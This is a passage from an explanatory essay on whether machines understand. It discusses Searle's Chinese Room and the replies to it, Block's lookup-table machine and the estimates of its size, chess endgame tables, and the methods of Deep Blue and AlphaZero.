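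In a 1982 exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books, Dennett argued that a whole often has properties that none of its parts has. A person can enjoy a pizza, but it would be foolish to look for the part of the person that enjoys it. Searle accepted the distinction between the whole and its parts but said it made no difference, because the man has no way to attach meanings to the symbols and neither does the room, even if it is the size of the Library of Congress.

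The best answer to the memorising man is the virtual mind reply, which holds that running the program in his head might create someone else who understands Chinese. In an argument reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Cole suggests asking the room in Chinese how tall it is, where it lives and what it had for breakfast. The replies would reflect beliefs and memories that come from the program, not from Searle. The same program might also answer questions in Korean, with quite different beliefs and memories, and deny in Korean that it knew any Chinese. If running the program creates someone who understands, that person is not Searle, and we should not expect Searle to notice.

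Searle responded to an early version of the virtual mind reply. The only reason to believe in a second mind, he wrote, is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He was right that the reply does not show that anyone in the room understands Chinese. But his own evidence has a similar weakness. The man in the room would report that he understood nothing whether or not the program had created a second mind, so his report has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Searle needs another reason to think the room contains no understanding. The reason he gives is that form is not enough for meaning, but the room was supposed to establish that.

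The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose thinks it very implausible that a person's calculations could produce a disembodied understanding without affecting that person's own consciousness. Many readers will agree, but this is a judgement about plausibility, and Searle had promised a refutation. In Scientific American (1990) he called it "simple and decisive" and said anyone could try it with a language they did not know.

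### Would a body help?

Other critics concede that a computer shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is, but think that a robot could. They suggest giving the computer a camera, arms and legs, and letting it learn as a child does, by seeing and handling things.

Searle first pointed out that anyone who makes this reply gives up part of strong AI, by admitting that handling symbols is not enough without the right connections to the world. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the legs, but he does not know this and matches them like any other squiggles.

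The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered that Searle had shown only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of connection between its symbols and the world, not that every connection would fail. Harnad, who described the symbol-grounding problem, objected more precisely that a camera turns light into signals, a physical process that symbol-matching cannot replace. If Searle handles only the symbols between the camera and the motors, he is not doing everything the robot does, so his failure to see what is in front of it proves little. If he also does the camera's job by looking at the scene himself, he does see it.

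Harnad did not use this to defend the idea that a program is enough. He thought that Searle had defeated the systems reply and that symbols get their meaning partly from the senses. He proposed the Total Turing Test, in which the candidate must do everything a person can do. It must talk, move about, and recognise, pick up, sort and name objects, and nobody should be able to tell its performance from a person's.

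Harnad preferred such a broad test because there are many ways to imitate a small part of what people can do. Programmers had already used special-purpose tricks to build systems that held simple conversations or described simple scenes. He expected that as a test covered more abilities, such tricks would stop working and general methods would replace them, until few ways of passing were left. A broader test should pass a smaller share of the systems that lack understanding. But it would also fail more systems that do understand, such as one that grasps everything said to it but cannot pick up a cup.

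A pass would not confirm strong AI in Searle's sense either. If a robot understands because cameras and motors connect its symbols to the world, then its program alone was not enough. Harnad also allowed that a robot might in principle match us in every respect and feel nothing, though he thought this very unlikely and doubted that anyone could ever test it. He later argued that even a robot with properly grounded symbols might lack feeling.

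### How do we know about other people?

Some critics of the Chinese Room argue that we judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, so if a computer does as well as they do, we should say that it understands too. Searle answered this in only a few lines. He said his question was what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they understand. He told his critics not to "feign anesthesia", meaning that they should not pretend to have no inner life.

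Searle's Chinese Room paper also argued that we should stop crediting a lifelike robot with a mind once we learnt that it was running a formal program. He thought we credit dogs and apes with minds partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and partly because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours.

Searle went further in his argument with Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that once we know a computer works by shuffling symbols, its behaviour is "no evidence at all for consciousness". This means that the likelihood ratio of a pass is exactly 1. But the thought experiment shows at most that a system could pass without understanding, and a pass can still be good evidence if that seldom happens. Searle can conclude that a pass is worthless only by assuming that every computer is like the man in the room.

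According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kurzweil argued that the same reasoning would show that brains do not understand, since they work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves. Searle can answer that each of us knows from our own case that a brain is enough for understanding. This is a real difference between people and computers, but it does not show which features of the brain are responsible. If the important feature is the way a brain organises information, a computer might share it.

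According to the encyclopedia, evolution poses a further difficulty for Searle. If a creature without conscious understanding could behave exactly like one that had it, natural selection could not have favoured the conscious one, since predators and mates would have treated the two alike. Searle could reply that the kind of brain that happened to evolve produces consciousness as it works. He would then need some other way to find out which machines produce consciousness too.

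### Can anyone test strong AI, or Searle's alternative?

If Searle is right, no score can establish that a program understands, however well the tester chooses the questions, hides the answers or rules out shortcuts. His argument still allows tests of understanding in the third sense, ability that carries over to new cases, because he grants the room as much of that ability as any test could require.

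Searle also thought that strong AI could be tested. When critics suggested that engineers might one day build devices with whatever powers a brain has, he objected only that this was a different claim from the original one, which he valued because it was precise enough to challenge. He challenged it by imagining that his own mind worked as the theory says and asking whether he would understand. This is a kind of test, but it relies on introspection rather than behaviour. Its weakness is that Searle can use introspection to learn only about his own mind.

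Scientists could investigate only part of Searle's position. In the 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, he called it a "testable, empirical" fact that certain brains cause mental states. He also thought that whether other materials can do the same was an empirical question, like whether some chemical other than chlorophyll can support photosynthesis. But he argued from the definition of a program that no program could ever be sufficient for mental states, whatever it ran on, so no experiment on a computer could count against that claim.

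Dennett asked how anyone would detect the special powers that Searle credits to brains. Searle had admitted to him that a computer could in principle control everything a human body does. The absence of those powers would therefore not change anything the body did or said, including what it said about its own feelings. Dennett wrote that if the powers are physical, they must have effects that other people can observe, and he wanted to know where those effects were.

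Searle replied that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull a train at the same speed while working on different principles, so a difference in how machines work need not appear in their performance. But anyone can tell the two engines apart by opening them up, because we know what steam engines and electric motors are. We do not yet know what to look for in a machine that might be conscious. Searle made much the same point in a 1999 review in The New York Review of Books, where he admitted that he could not prove that a computer was not conscious, any more than he could prove that his chair was not. He thought that the first step towards building a conscious machine was to find out how the brain produces consciousness.

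Researchers could compare what happens in people's brains when they understand a sentence and when they do not. They would have to rely on people's reports to tell the two cases apart, so they would still be judging the other evidence by behaviour. They could then look for the same process in a machine. A match would, on Searle's view, be good evidence of understanding, but a mismatch would be hard to interpret because the machine might understand by other means.

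The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the old cells did. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought Searle's view implied that the person would go on speaking as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Nobody listening could tell when this happened, and the person would insist that nothing had changed.

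Strong AI cannot be tested by behaviour alone if understanding means conscious grasp, and neither can Searle's alternative. Both sides need a theory of what produces understanding, and neither has one that the other accepts.

### Is the thought experiment rigged?

Dennett called the Chinese Room an "intuition pump", a story that prompts a reaction but is not itself an argument. According to the New Statesman (2024), he thought some such stories were helpful and this one deeply unhelpful. The story suggests a man flicking through a manual, when the program would need billions of lines.

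The first complaint is that Searle assumes perfect answers. He began with Schank's program, which could answer only a few questions about each story, and then supposed that the programmers had become so good that nobody could tell the answers from a native speaker's. A picture of rule-following that suits Schank's program may not suit one that can discuss anything. However, the assumption grants Searle's opponents every success they could hope for. It misleads only if the reader keeps picturing the simple program while judging the more capable one.

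Dennett thought Searle's description made the system sound trivial, and the two quarrelled over one phrase in it. Searle had made fun of the idea that a man and some "bits of paper" could together understand Chinese. Dennett and Hofstadter misquoted this as "a few slips of paper" in a book they edited, and repeated the mistake five times. Dennett apologised in The New York Review of Books but said their case didn't depend on the misquotation, because "bits of paper" already had that effect. Searle answered that he had always meant a very large number of bits.

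Speed matters as well as size. Kurzweil wrote in The New York Review of Books that the man would spend millions of years on a program billions of pages long, and that the people outside would be dead before he answered. Searle replied that he had never supposed a man could really do it. The example was meant to show that handling symbols does not produce meaning, even after billions of steps.

Dennett had a more careful argument about speed. Two machines running the same program, one a million times slower than the other, have the same abilities in one sense, but only the fast one could guide a body through the world. Dennett thought this might be a reason to call only the fast one a mind. He also thought it possible that no electronic computer would ever be fast enough to match a brain. That would be a discovery about engineering, which he distinguished sharply from Searle's claim that the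 right program would not be enough at any speed. In a later letter to The New York Review of Books, he complained that Searle's only response to the article had been to declare its points irrelevant.

Searle has some reason to reject the objection that the room is too slow to understand. If a program is enough for understanding, as strong AI claims, then a slow machine should understand too, only slowly. The objection therefore adds a condition to strong AI. But speed and size can also make our reactions unreliable. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot be an electromagnetic wave. Light is an electromagnetic wave, but a hand moves the magnet far too slowly to produce waves that anyone can see. The Churchlands agreed with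 Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, but they objected to treating our reaction to it as a discovery about every possible system.

Stories that prompt the opposite reaction are also easy to tell. Cole imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious and knew what it was doing. These neurons might find it absurd that passing chemicals to one another could produce someone who understands English, but they would be wrong. Searle asks us to look at the room from the position of the man inside, who is about as well placed to judge the whole system as one neuron is to judge a brain.

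I would not call this cheating, since Searle states openly what the man knows and what he does not.

 But the story adds little for a reader who doubts that the man's ignorance tells us about the whole system.

### Language models

Schank's programmers wrote their rules about restaurants by hand. A language model instead produces each word by arithmetic on billions of numbers that training has adjusted. Searle did not think this kind of difference mattered. In his 1999 review in The New York Review of Books, he considered neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models, and replied that a symbol-shuffling machine can carry out any computation that a network can. A man in a room could therefore do a language model's arithmetic by hand. For a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, this would take him roughly 200 billion steps per word. At one step a second, he would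 need more than 6,000 years to produce the first word, so the complaints about size and speed apply fully.

Some philosophers accepted Searle's verdict on Schank's program but not on neural networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Andy Clark took this view in 1991, as the Churchlands had before him. Clark agreed that Schank's program knew nothing about restaurants, but thought that brains owe their abilities to flexible structures that rule-based programs lack and networks might have. The difference between rule-based programs and networks matters more now that language models can talk about restaurants and almost anything else. Their success does not refute Searle, because his argument already assumes that a program can answer as well as a person who understands.

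The encyclopedia's entry mentions ChatGPT as a familiar model of the virtual agents in the virtual mind reply. One running system can produce several characters with different knowledge and personalities, so it matters whether a tester is asking about the system or a character. Searle pointed out that a programmer can make a computer print "I am conscious", so a character's claim to understand is weak evidence that either the character or the system does.

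Recent work on language models often addresses a narrower question than Searle's. In 2026, Lin advised describing what these systems can do in functional terms. This advice is compatible with the Chinese Room because it does not credit them with a human-like grasp of meaning. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, from 2025, examines how models come to connect what they have learnt. Searle would have called such connections more syntax, but for someone who thinks a word's meaning comes from its role among other words, they are among the best evidence of understanding a tester could find.

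## Could a large enough table of answers pass any test?

Anyone who looks inside a language model for signs of understanding assumes that it matters how a system arrives at its answers, not only how good they are. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block defended this assumption by imagining a machine that finds every reply in a lookup table, a list that pairs each possible input with a stored output. The machine can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block thought it obvious that it has no intelligence at all.

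Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not being cleverer than somebody else. This comes closest to the third sense of understanding, ability that carries over to new cases, but he held that intelligence depends on how a system works rather than on what it can do.

Block was arguing against behaviourists, and he gave them the strongest definition of intelligence he could find, which is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. This definition does not depend on a judge, who might be gullible or prejudiced. It also avoids a standard objection to behaviourism, that people can pretend. Someone in pain can hide it, and someone who feels fine can act as if in agony, so pain cannot just be a way of behaving. But a clever person who acts stupid still has the capacity to answer sensibly. It is also hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent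 without being intelligent, which is what Block designed his machine to do.

### How the machine works

The recipe has four steps:

1. List every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because there are only so many ways to press the keys.
2. Keep the strings that read as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly.
3. When the judge types a sentence, find the strings that begin with it, pick one at random and type its second sentence.
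4. When the judge answers, find the strings that begin with all three sentences so far, pick one and type its fourth. Continue in this way until the hour is up.

Suppose the judge types "Did you sleep well?" The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that question and types the next line, "No, next door's dog barked all night". If the judge then asks what sort of dog it is, the machine looks for a conversation that begins with those three sentences, and the next line may be "A beagle". The programmers would need to write the replies for one consistent character, and Block suggested his Aunt Bertha. They could save space by storing the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the judge might say.

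Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit it shows belongs to the programmers, who thought of every line. He therefore held that two systems could respond alike in every possible situation yet differ in intelligence, because of what happens inside them between question and answer. He called this view psychologism.

Block's psychologism excludes at least one way of producing good answers, looking them all up, but it leaves room for many others, though it may sound like prejudice against unfamiliar minds. Block imagined Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to process information quite differently from ours. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

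### Borrowed intelligence

A critic might complain that this changes the meaning of "intelligent", since we normally judge intelligence by what people say and do. Block replied with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, waits for the reply, and plays that reply on the first board. By continuing this way, he plays brilliantly in both games. Anyone would take him for a genius until they learnt the method, which he found in a comic book. We already accept that a performance can mislead us in this way, so Block's argument doesn't change the word's meaning.

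A tester could catch Jones easily. He is relaying a single game between the grandmasters, so he can never beat both of them, and if he had to play one of them alone, he would have no moves to copy. The table machine has no such weakness during the hour its table covers, because its programmers finish their work before the conversation starts and never need to hear the questions.

Block argued that a machine could have intelligence of its own, rather than its programmers'. Engineers might one day build in general methods for learning and solving problems, and the resulting intelligence would belong to the machine, just as ours belongs to us even though our parents helped to produce it. The table machine is different because whenever it makes a pun, one of its programmers has already thought of that pun for that conversation.

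The machine's basic fault, however, is its simple processing rather than its copying. Block added in a note that a table created by cosmic accident, with no programmers, would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple. He thought that intelligence needs a certain richness of processing, perhaps involving abstract principles, but admitted that he could not say much more about it. This is enough to rule out a table, but it is little help to a tester, who will mostly meet far more complicated machines.

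### A definition or a piece of evidence?

Block realised that the table would be enormous. He started with an estimate of about 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences, supposed that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences in an hour. That gives 10^1500 strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree would be smaller, because it branches only when the judge speaks, but 50 remarks by the judge would still give about 10^750 branches.

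He answered that the machine only has to be logically possible. A definition of intelligence should hold in every case we can coherently describe, so one imaginary exception is enough to refute it. Another objection was that the programmers must know in advance how long the test will last. He replied that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a five-hundred-year test.

Such a table would defeat a definition of thinking as passing the test, but Turing said he did not want to give a definition. The philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot take him to have claimed only that a machine that did well in his test would in fact be thinking, and a machine that could never exist is not a counterexample to that claim. Because the table is too big to build, it will also never be one of the systems that pass without understanding, so it gives no reason to think that the likelihood ratio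 of a pass is low.

Dennett suggested excluding the table by defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without letting the amount of searching grow explosively. Block replied that this concedes his point, because it adds a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also doubted that the condition would exclude everything it should. A computer might predict what you would say by calculating the movements of every particle in your body, solving the same equations again and again. It would need no giant table, but he thought it would arguably be calculating trajectories rather than thinking.

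### Would the table really lack intelligence?

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami accepted that the machine is unintelligent, but argued in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that this is because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. He concluded that the example supports a kind of behaviourism.

A judge might expose the machine by asking about this morning's news or a loud noise outside, because the programmers wrote its answers before either happened. Block suggested that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years. That would explain why the machine doesn't know the news, but not why it missed the noise. If the rules also put every candidate in a silent room, nothing it typed would have to reveal that it was a machine.

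Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues instead that a machine of this kind would have beliefs and intelligence. His version uses a huge set of spreadsheets to control a whole human body. Each row lists an input from the senses, an output to the muscles, and the number of the sheet to open next. With only one sheet, the machine would always respond to the same input in the same way, so it could not learn. Moving between sheets allows earlier events to affect later responses.

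The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson had objected that such a machine is static, because someone has written almost everything down in advance. Pelczar replies that a demon with perfect foresight might have written down all your possible reactions before you were born, and you would still have a mind. But the machine uses its list to produce its answers, while the demon's notebook has no effect on your reactions. Pelczar anticipates this and supposes that the demon also uses the notebook to move your brain from each state to the next. Many readers may then be less sure that you are the one doing the thinking.

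The most detailed objection is in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* by McDermott (2013), the computer scientist who was willing to call Deep Blue a little bit intelligent. He began by asking how the table could be made. If actors improvised every reply beforehand, the table would be a recording of their minds, and the judge would in effect be talking to the actors after a delay. He therefore ruled out tables made this way.

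He then supposed that a program could model everything about Aunt Bertha's mind except, perhaps, conscious experience. The program runs in a loop in which it reads a remark, works out a reply from what it knows, updates what it knows, and waits for the next remark. A compiler, which prepares programs to run, can speed up a loop by doing some of its work in advance. With unlimited space, a compiler could take every possible first remark and store the reply along with the updated knowledge. It could then do the same for every possible second remark, and so on until it had covered the whole hour. The stored knowledge would then no longer be needed, and the remaining list of remarks and replies would be the table.

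None of these changes affects the program's answers. McDermott couldn't find a point at which an intelligent program would have stopped being intelligent, so he concluded that the table might be intelligent too.

But the compiler cannot store Aunt Bertha's reply without running the part of the model that works it out. If the model thinks, the thinking happens while the compiler is making the table, and the table is a recording of it. McDermott rejected the actors' table for this reason. The fact that the changes are gradual doesn't prove much either, since a man who loses one hair at a time can still end up bald.

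### How large would it have to be?

McDermott also estimated the table's size more carefully. He limited the judge to 500 characters per turn and mostly to the 10,000 most common words, and still found about 10^367 possible remarks. This is much higher than the earlier estimate, partly because his limit allows longer remarks and his table has to cover nonsense as well as sense. For 50 exchanges, the total is (10^367)^50, or 10^18,350. He gives 10^17,500, but the slip makes no practical difference. A convincing table would also have to store pauses, because Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

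The Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque gives a simpler example in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). A man who cannot add sits in a room with a very large book, and people hand him lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. The book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The first number tells him which chapter to open, the second which section, and at the last level he finds the sum of the list and copies it out. He looks up the sums instead of adding, so Searle seems to be right that giving correct answers does not require the ability being tested.

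But the book would need (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries, and the universe is usually estimated to have about 10^80 atoms. Levesque gives 10^100 atoms, but the book would be impossible on either figure. He put the limit of storage in 2009 at about 10^20 numbers, which would cover only lists of two ten-digit numbers. A book with just 10^20 of the possible lists would be useless, because a random list would have a 1 in 10^180 chance of being in it.

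Levesque then described a second book, short enough to memorise. It contains a 10 by 10 table of single-digit sums, with instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. He argued that anyone who learns it really can add, even if nobody has told them that the marks are numbers. In his view, the first book seemed to support Searle only because we forgot that it could not exist.

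If someone adds a twenty-first number to the list, the large book has no entry for it, but the short procedure needs only a small change. Adapting to a new case this easily is a modest form of understanding in the third sense. The man may still have no idea what a number is, so he may lack the grasp of meaning that Searle was asking about.

Shieber defended the Turing test by arguing that no physically possible machine could store the table. He concluded that someone testing real machines need not worry that the table is logically possible.

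### Checking the arithmetic

In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino tried to show that even a short conversation needs an impossibly large table. They assumed that a reply depends on just 50 words, including whatever the machine has to remember of the conversation so far, and that the vocabulary has only 1,024 words. Since 1,024 is 2^10, there are 2^500 possible sequences of 50 words, or about 3 × 10^150.

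Most of these sequences are gibberish, so they allowed for redundancy, the part of a text that grammar and context make predictable. They assumed a redundancy of 3/4 and divided the number of sequences by four, to get 2^498, but they should have divided the exponent by four. If three-quarters of a text is predictable, it carries a quarter of the information it otherwise could, so picking out one sequence takes 125 bits instead of 500. That leaves about 2^125 sequences, or 4 × 10^37.

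The mistake matters because van Emden and Vellino compared their result with the number of elementary particles in the universe, which is far larger than 4 × 10^37. Nobody could build a table with 4 × 10^37 entries, but its size alone does not make it physically impossible. Each further word multiplies the number of entries by nearly six, though, and at 107 words, which take less than a minute to read aloud, the table would have more entries than the universe has atoms. Their conclusion therefore holds for a conversation only slightly longer than the one they chose. Block called his own figure of 10^15 sensible sentences arbitrary, but it implies almost exactly the same growth per word.

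Van Emden and Vellino made a smaller error about chess. They assumed 10^50 positions at 10 bytes each and gave the total as 10^39 gigabytes. The correct total is 10^51 bytes, or 10^42 gigabytes, though either amount is far too much to store.

They believed such numbers made the Chinese Room irrelevant to Turing's test, but they had first simplified the room into a library with a stored reply to every message. Searle's rule book may contain any program, including a compact one that calculates its replies. Size is a strong objection to Block's table if someone proposes the table as a real rival explanation of how a machine passed the test, but it counts against Searle's argument only if every program that could pass would have to be a table.

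### Chess endings, where the table fits

A table works for small enough tasks. In 1977 M. R. B. Clarke reported one for the chess ending in which a king and pawn face a lone king. It had 24 × 64 × 64 = 98,304 entries. Each king can stand on any of 64 squares. The pawn needs only 24, because it never stands on the first or last rank and the left half of the board mirrors the right. A program could play the ending perfectly by looking up each position.

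Around the same time, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Labs made a table of about 4 million entries for the harder ending of king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen can force a win from all but a few starting positions, and chess masters could ordinarily do so against any human opponent. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, the former world correspondence champion Hans Berliner and the Canadian champion Lawrence Day played the queen's side against a defense taken from Thompson's table. They tried many times and never won.

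| Table | Entries | Could anyone store it? |
|---|---|---|
| King and pawn against king | 98,304 | Yes |
| King and queen against king and rook | About 4 million | Yes |
| Sums of two ten-digit numbers | 10^20 | Barely, in 2009 |
| Replies that depend on 50 words | 4 × 10^37 | No |
| Every chess position | Up to 10^50 | No |
| Sums of twenty ten-digit numbers | 10^200 | No |
| An hour's conversation, by Block's figures | 10^1500 | No |

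Van Emden and Vellino agree with Searle that looking up a move in Thompson's table takes no thought. The objection that such a table could not exist fails here, because this one does. The masters' failure to win showed that the program's moves were excellent, but the moves would have been just as good with no understanding behind them. A test is therefore not informative just because experts find it hard. It must also allow more possible questions than anyone could answer in advance.

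### Four programs for one ending

After failing to win, Berliner and Day wanted to know the main ideas behind the program's defence. They could not get an answer from the program or from Thompson, because the table listed moves without reasons. The British AI researcher Donald Michie thought this was a serious fault even in a program that played perfectly.

Van Emden and Vellino describe four ways to program the ending. The first is the full table, which needs a lot of memory and almost no calculation. The second is the opposite, a short program that contains the rules of chess and searches every line of play to the end.

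A third program groups positions that call for the same move and stores features by which to recognise each group. This replaces millions of entries with a much smaller set of rules. For the fourth program, a chess expert divides the ending into stages, each with a goal such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. The program recognises which stage it has reached and searches only as far as the next goal. With ten options at each turn, a search twelve turns deep covers 10^12 lines of play, but three searches of four turns each cover only 30,000 in total.

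| Program | Main cost | Can a person understand it? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | Memory | No, it gives no reasons | Yes, as with a telephone directory |
| Full search | Calculation | Yes, it contains little but the rules | No, there are too many moves to follow |
| Rules that suggest moves | Some of each | Yes | Yes |
| Rules that suggest goals, with short searches | Some of each | Yes | Yes |

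Michie used the term "human window" for the range of programs that people can both understand and carry out. His reasons were practical. In the 1970s the steel company Hoogovens let a computer control a rolling mill and kept human operators to step in if something went wrong. The operators could not understand what the computer was doing, so they were tempted to interfere when it was working well. Once they had learnt to leave it alone, they failed to act when they were needed.

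Van Emden and Vellino also argue that using concepts saves money. Memory and processing both cost money, and the extreme programs use a great deal of one to save a little of the other. The cheapest computer that could play the ending would therefore run a program in between, one that uses concepts such as "drive the king to the edge". They admit that this is only theoretical for such a small ending, since any computer now on sale can hold the full table. For larger tasks, the argument suggests why machines with limited resources, like brains with limited resources, might come to rely on concepts.

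Even so, a program inside the window need not understand anything. The machines that played Nim followed a rule well inside it. Michie's test measures whether people can understand a program, not whether the program understands the game. Van Emden and Vellino say only that an explanation of this kind is necessary for calling something a cognitive act. Even that may be too strong, because a machine might understand a game in a way that people could not follow.

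### Is a language model a giant table?

A language model is far too small to be a table of conversations. At two bytes per number, a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers takes up about 200 gigabytes. To store a reply for each of the 4 × 10^37 sequences in the corrected estimate, it would have to fit about 2 × 10^26 replies into every byte. So if a model keeps replying sensibly through a long, unplanned conversation, it must be producing many of its replies by some more general method.

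This rules out only a complete table. The answers to a benchmark of 10,000 questions, at 100 characters each, take up one megabyte, and the same model has room for 200,000 such sets of answers. Its size therefore does not rule out that it memorised the answers to a fixed test. Even in open conversation, a system could mix stored passages with simple tricks. Block himself suggested such a hybrid, which would use fewer resources than a complete table to do as well as an ordinary, easily bored person. McDermott objected that nobody has shown how a few tricks could get a program through a serious test, and that anyone who succeeded would probably have had to solve real problems in AI.

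David Dowe and Alan Hájek have proposed that, to pass the test, a program should have to be reasonably compact as well as converse well. The idea is that a small program can cover so many cases only if it has compressed a lot of information about the world. This requirement would exclude the table, and passing would be good evidence that the program uses some general method. It would not show which method, or whether the method would still work if the questions changed. Bouton's formula for Nim, for example, is very compact, but it stops working after a small change to the rules.

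Compactness also doesn't settle whether a system consciously understands anything, and Block has not relied on it for that question. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. According to Pelczar, Block replied that the only systems we are sure are sentient work mainly by electrochemical signals, and that it would be foolish to assume this doesn't matter. A language model would fail that standard whatever its size.

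Unlike Thompson's table, a language model can also answer when a chess player asks for the idea behind a move. Van Emden and Vellino proposed a test in which a program has to play chess, comment on its opponent's moves and explain its own. A plausible explanation would be better evidence than a good move alone, but the tester would have to check that the explanation was related to how the model chose the move.

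## How do chess and Go programs win, and do they understand the games?

Nobody has found a perfect strategy for chess or Go, and no table could list every position in either game. A program that beats a champion therefore has to choose good moves in positions that nobody has worked out for it. Programmers have found several ways to make programs do this, and a win is evidence of different things depending on the method.

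### Deep Blue

Deep Blue looked ahead from the current position and scored the positions it reached. The basic method is called minimax:

1. List every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to a chosen depth.
2. Score the position at the end of each line.
3. Work backwards, assuming that each side always chooses the move with the best score for itself.

This is backward induction with estimates at the end instead of proven results.

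A refinement called alpha–beta pruning lets the program skip most lines of play. Suppose that White's first option guarantees a small advantage. The program then examines a second option and finds a reply that wins a rook for Black. It can drop the second option without examining Black's other replies, because Black can already win the rook. With 32 options per turn, there are about 10^18 lines of 12 turns, counting each side's turns separately. If the program always examines the best moves first, it needs to examine only about two billion of them. At 100 million positions a second, that takes about 20 seconds instead of more than 300 years.

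The pruned search gives the same answer as a full search to the same depth. This weakens van Gelder's argument that a machine shows some intelligence by ignoring nearly all the lines of play, because a simple comparison of scores rules out most of those lines. Rules of thumb still help the program decide which moves to examine first.

Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built Deep Blue at IBM, described the rest of the design in 2002. The machine scored positions using about 8,000 features, such as king safety. The team set the weights largely by hand and built the scoring into 480 custom chips. Grandmasters helped prepare an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and endgame tables covered every position with five pieces or fewer. The machine's main contribution was speed, since people had supplied nearly all its knowledge of chess.

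Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. He complained about the conditions because IBM's team could study his whole career and adjust the program between games, while he had seen almost nothing of how the new machine played. In the second game, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and made a quiet move that kept Kasparov's pieces restricted. He thought this looked like a human grandmaster's choice and asked to see the machine's records. IBM denied any interference and later published the records, but it refused another match and retired the machine.

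If a human had helped Deep Blue in that game, the game would be worthless as evidence about the machine, but nobody has shown that this happened. Kasparov's other complaints concern whether Deep Blue was the stronger player, and six games are hardly enough to settle that. There is no such doubt about today's best programs, because no human can compete with them.

### Hofstadter's change of mind

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. He suggested that such a program might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue could only play chess. Hofstadter kept his view of intelligence but now said that chess did not require thought.

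Hofstadter had good reason to drop his assumption that a system without general intelligence would almost never beat a champion, although doing so can look like moving the goalposts. Anyone can read how Deep Blue worked and see that it had no ability outside chess. A sceptic would be unfair only if they made the same change after every success, whatever the system's design.

Other researchers wondered whether chess had been the right test. AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997), a collection of papers from a workshop on the match, includes "Does Deep Blue use AI?" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough".

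Deep Blue could handle new positions, as most positions in the middle of a game have never occurred before, but it could not adapt to new rules by itself. If someone had given the bishop an extra move, a good human player could have adapted within an afternoon, but IBM would have had to redesign chips and rewrite part of the scoring. Deep Blue's win was therefore weak evidence of understanding in the third sense, ability that carries over to new cases.

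### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Deep Blue's method did not work for Go. A player often has more than 200 legal moves, and nobody could write good rules for scoring a position. The AI company DeepMind instead trained a neural network to judge positions. Its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaGo's 37th move in one game as a complete surprise to Lee and the commentators.

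AlphaGo began by imitating human games. Its successor AlphaZero started from the rules alone, and the same method worked for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, explain how it learns:

1. A network receives a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. At first these outputs are worthless, because the network's numbers are random.
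2. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each follows a line of play, and the network's outputs guide the choice of moves to explore.
3. The program favours the moves that it explored most and plays against itself until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the choices the search made, and its estimate closer to the actual result.
5. The improved network plays more games, and the cycle repeats.

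The search has to divide its time between promising moves and neglected ones. In simplified form, it explores whichever move has the highest value of:

average result so far + c × network's probability × √(total simulations) ÷ (1 + simulations of this move)

Here c is a constant. As an invented example, let c be 1 and suppose the program has run 100 simulations. Move A has a probability of 60%, has had 80 simulations and has an average result of 0.50, so its value is 0.50 + 0.6 × 10 ÷ 81, or about 0.57. Move B has a probability of 10%, has had three simulations and has an average result of 0.45, so its value is 0.45 + 0.1 × 10 ÷ 4, or 0.70. The program simulates B next because its value is higher.

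The search usually finds slightly better moves than the network would choose alone, because it checks where the network's first guesses lead. Training then improves those guesses, which makes the next search better.

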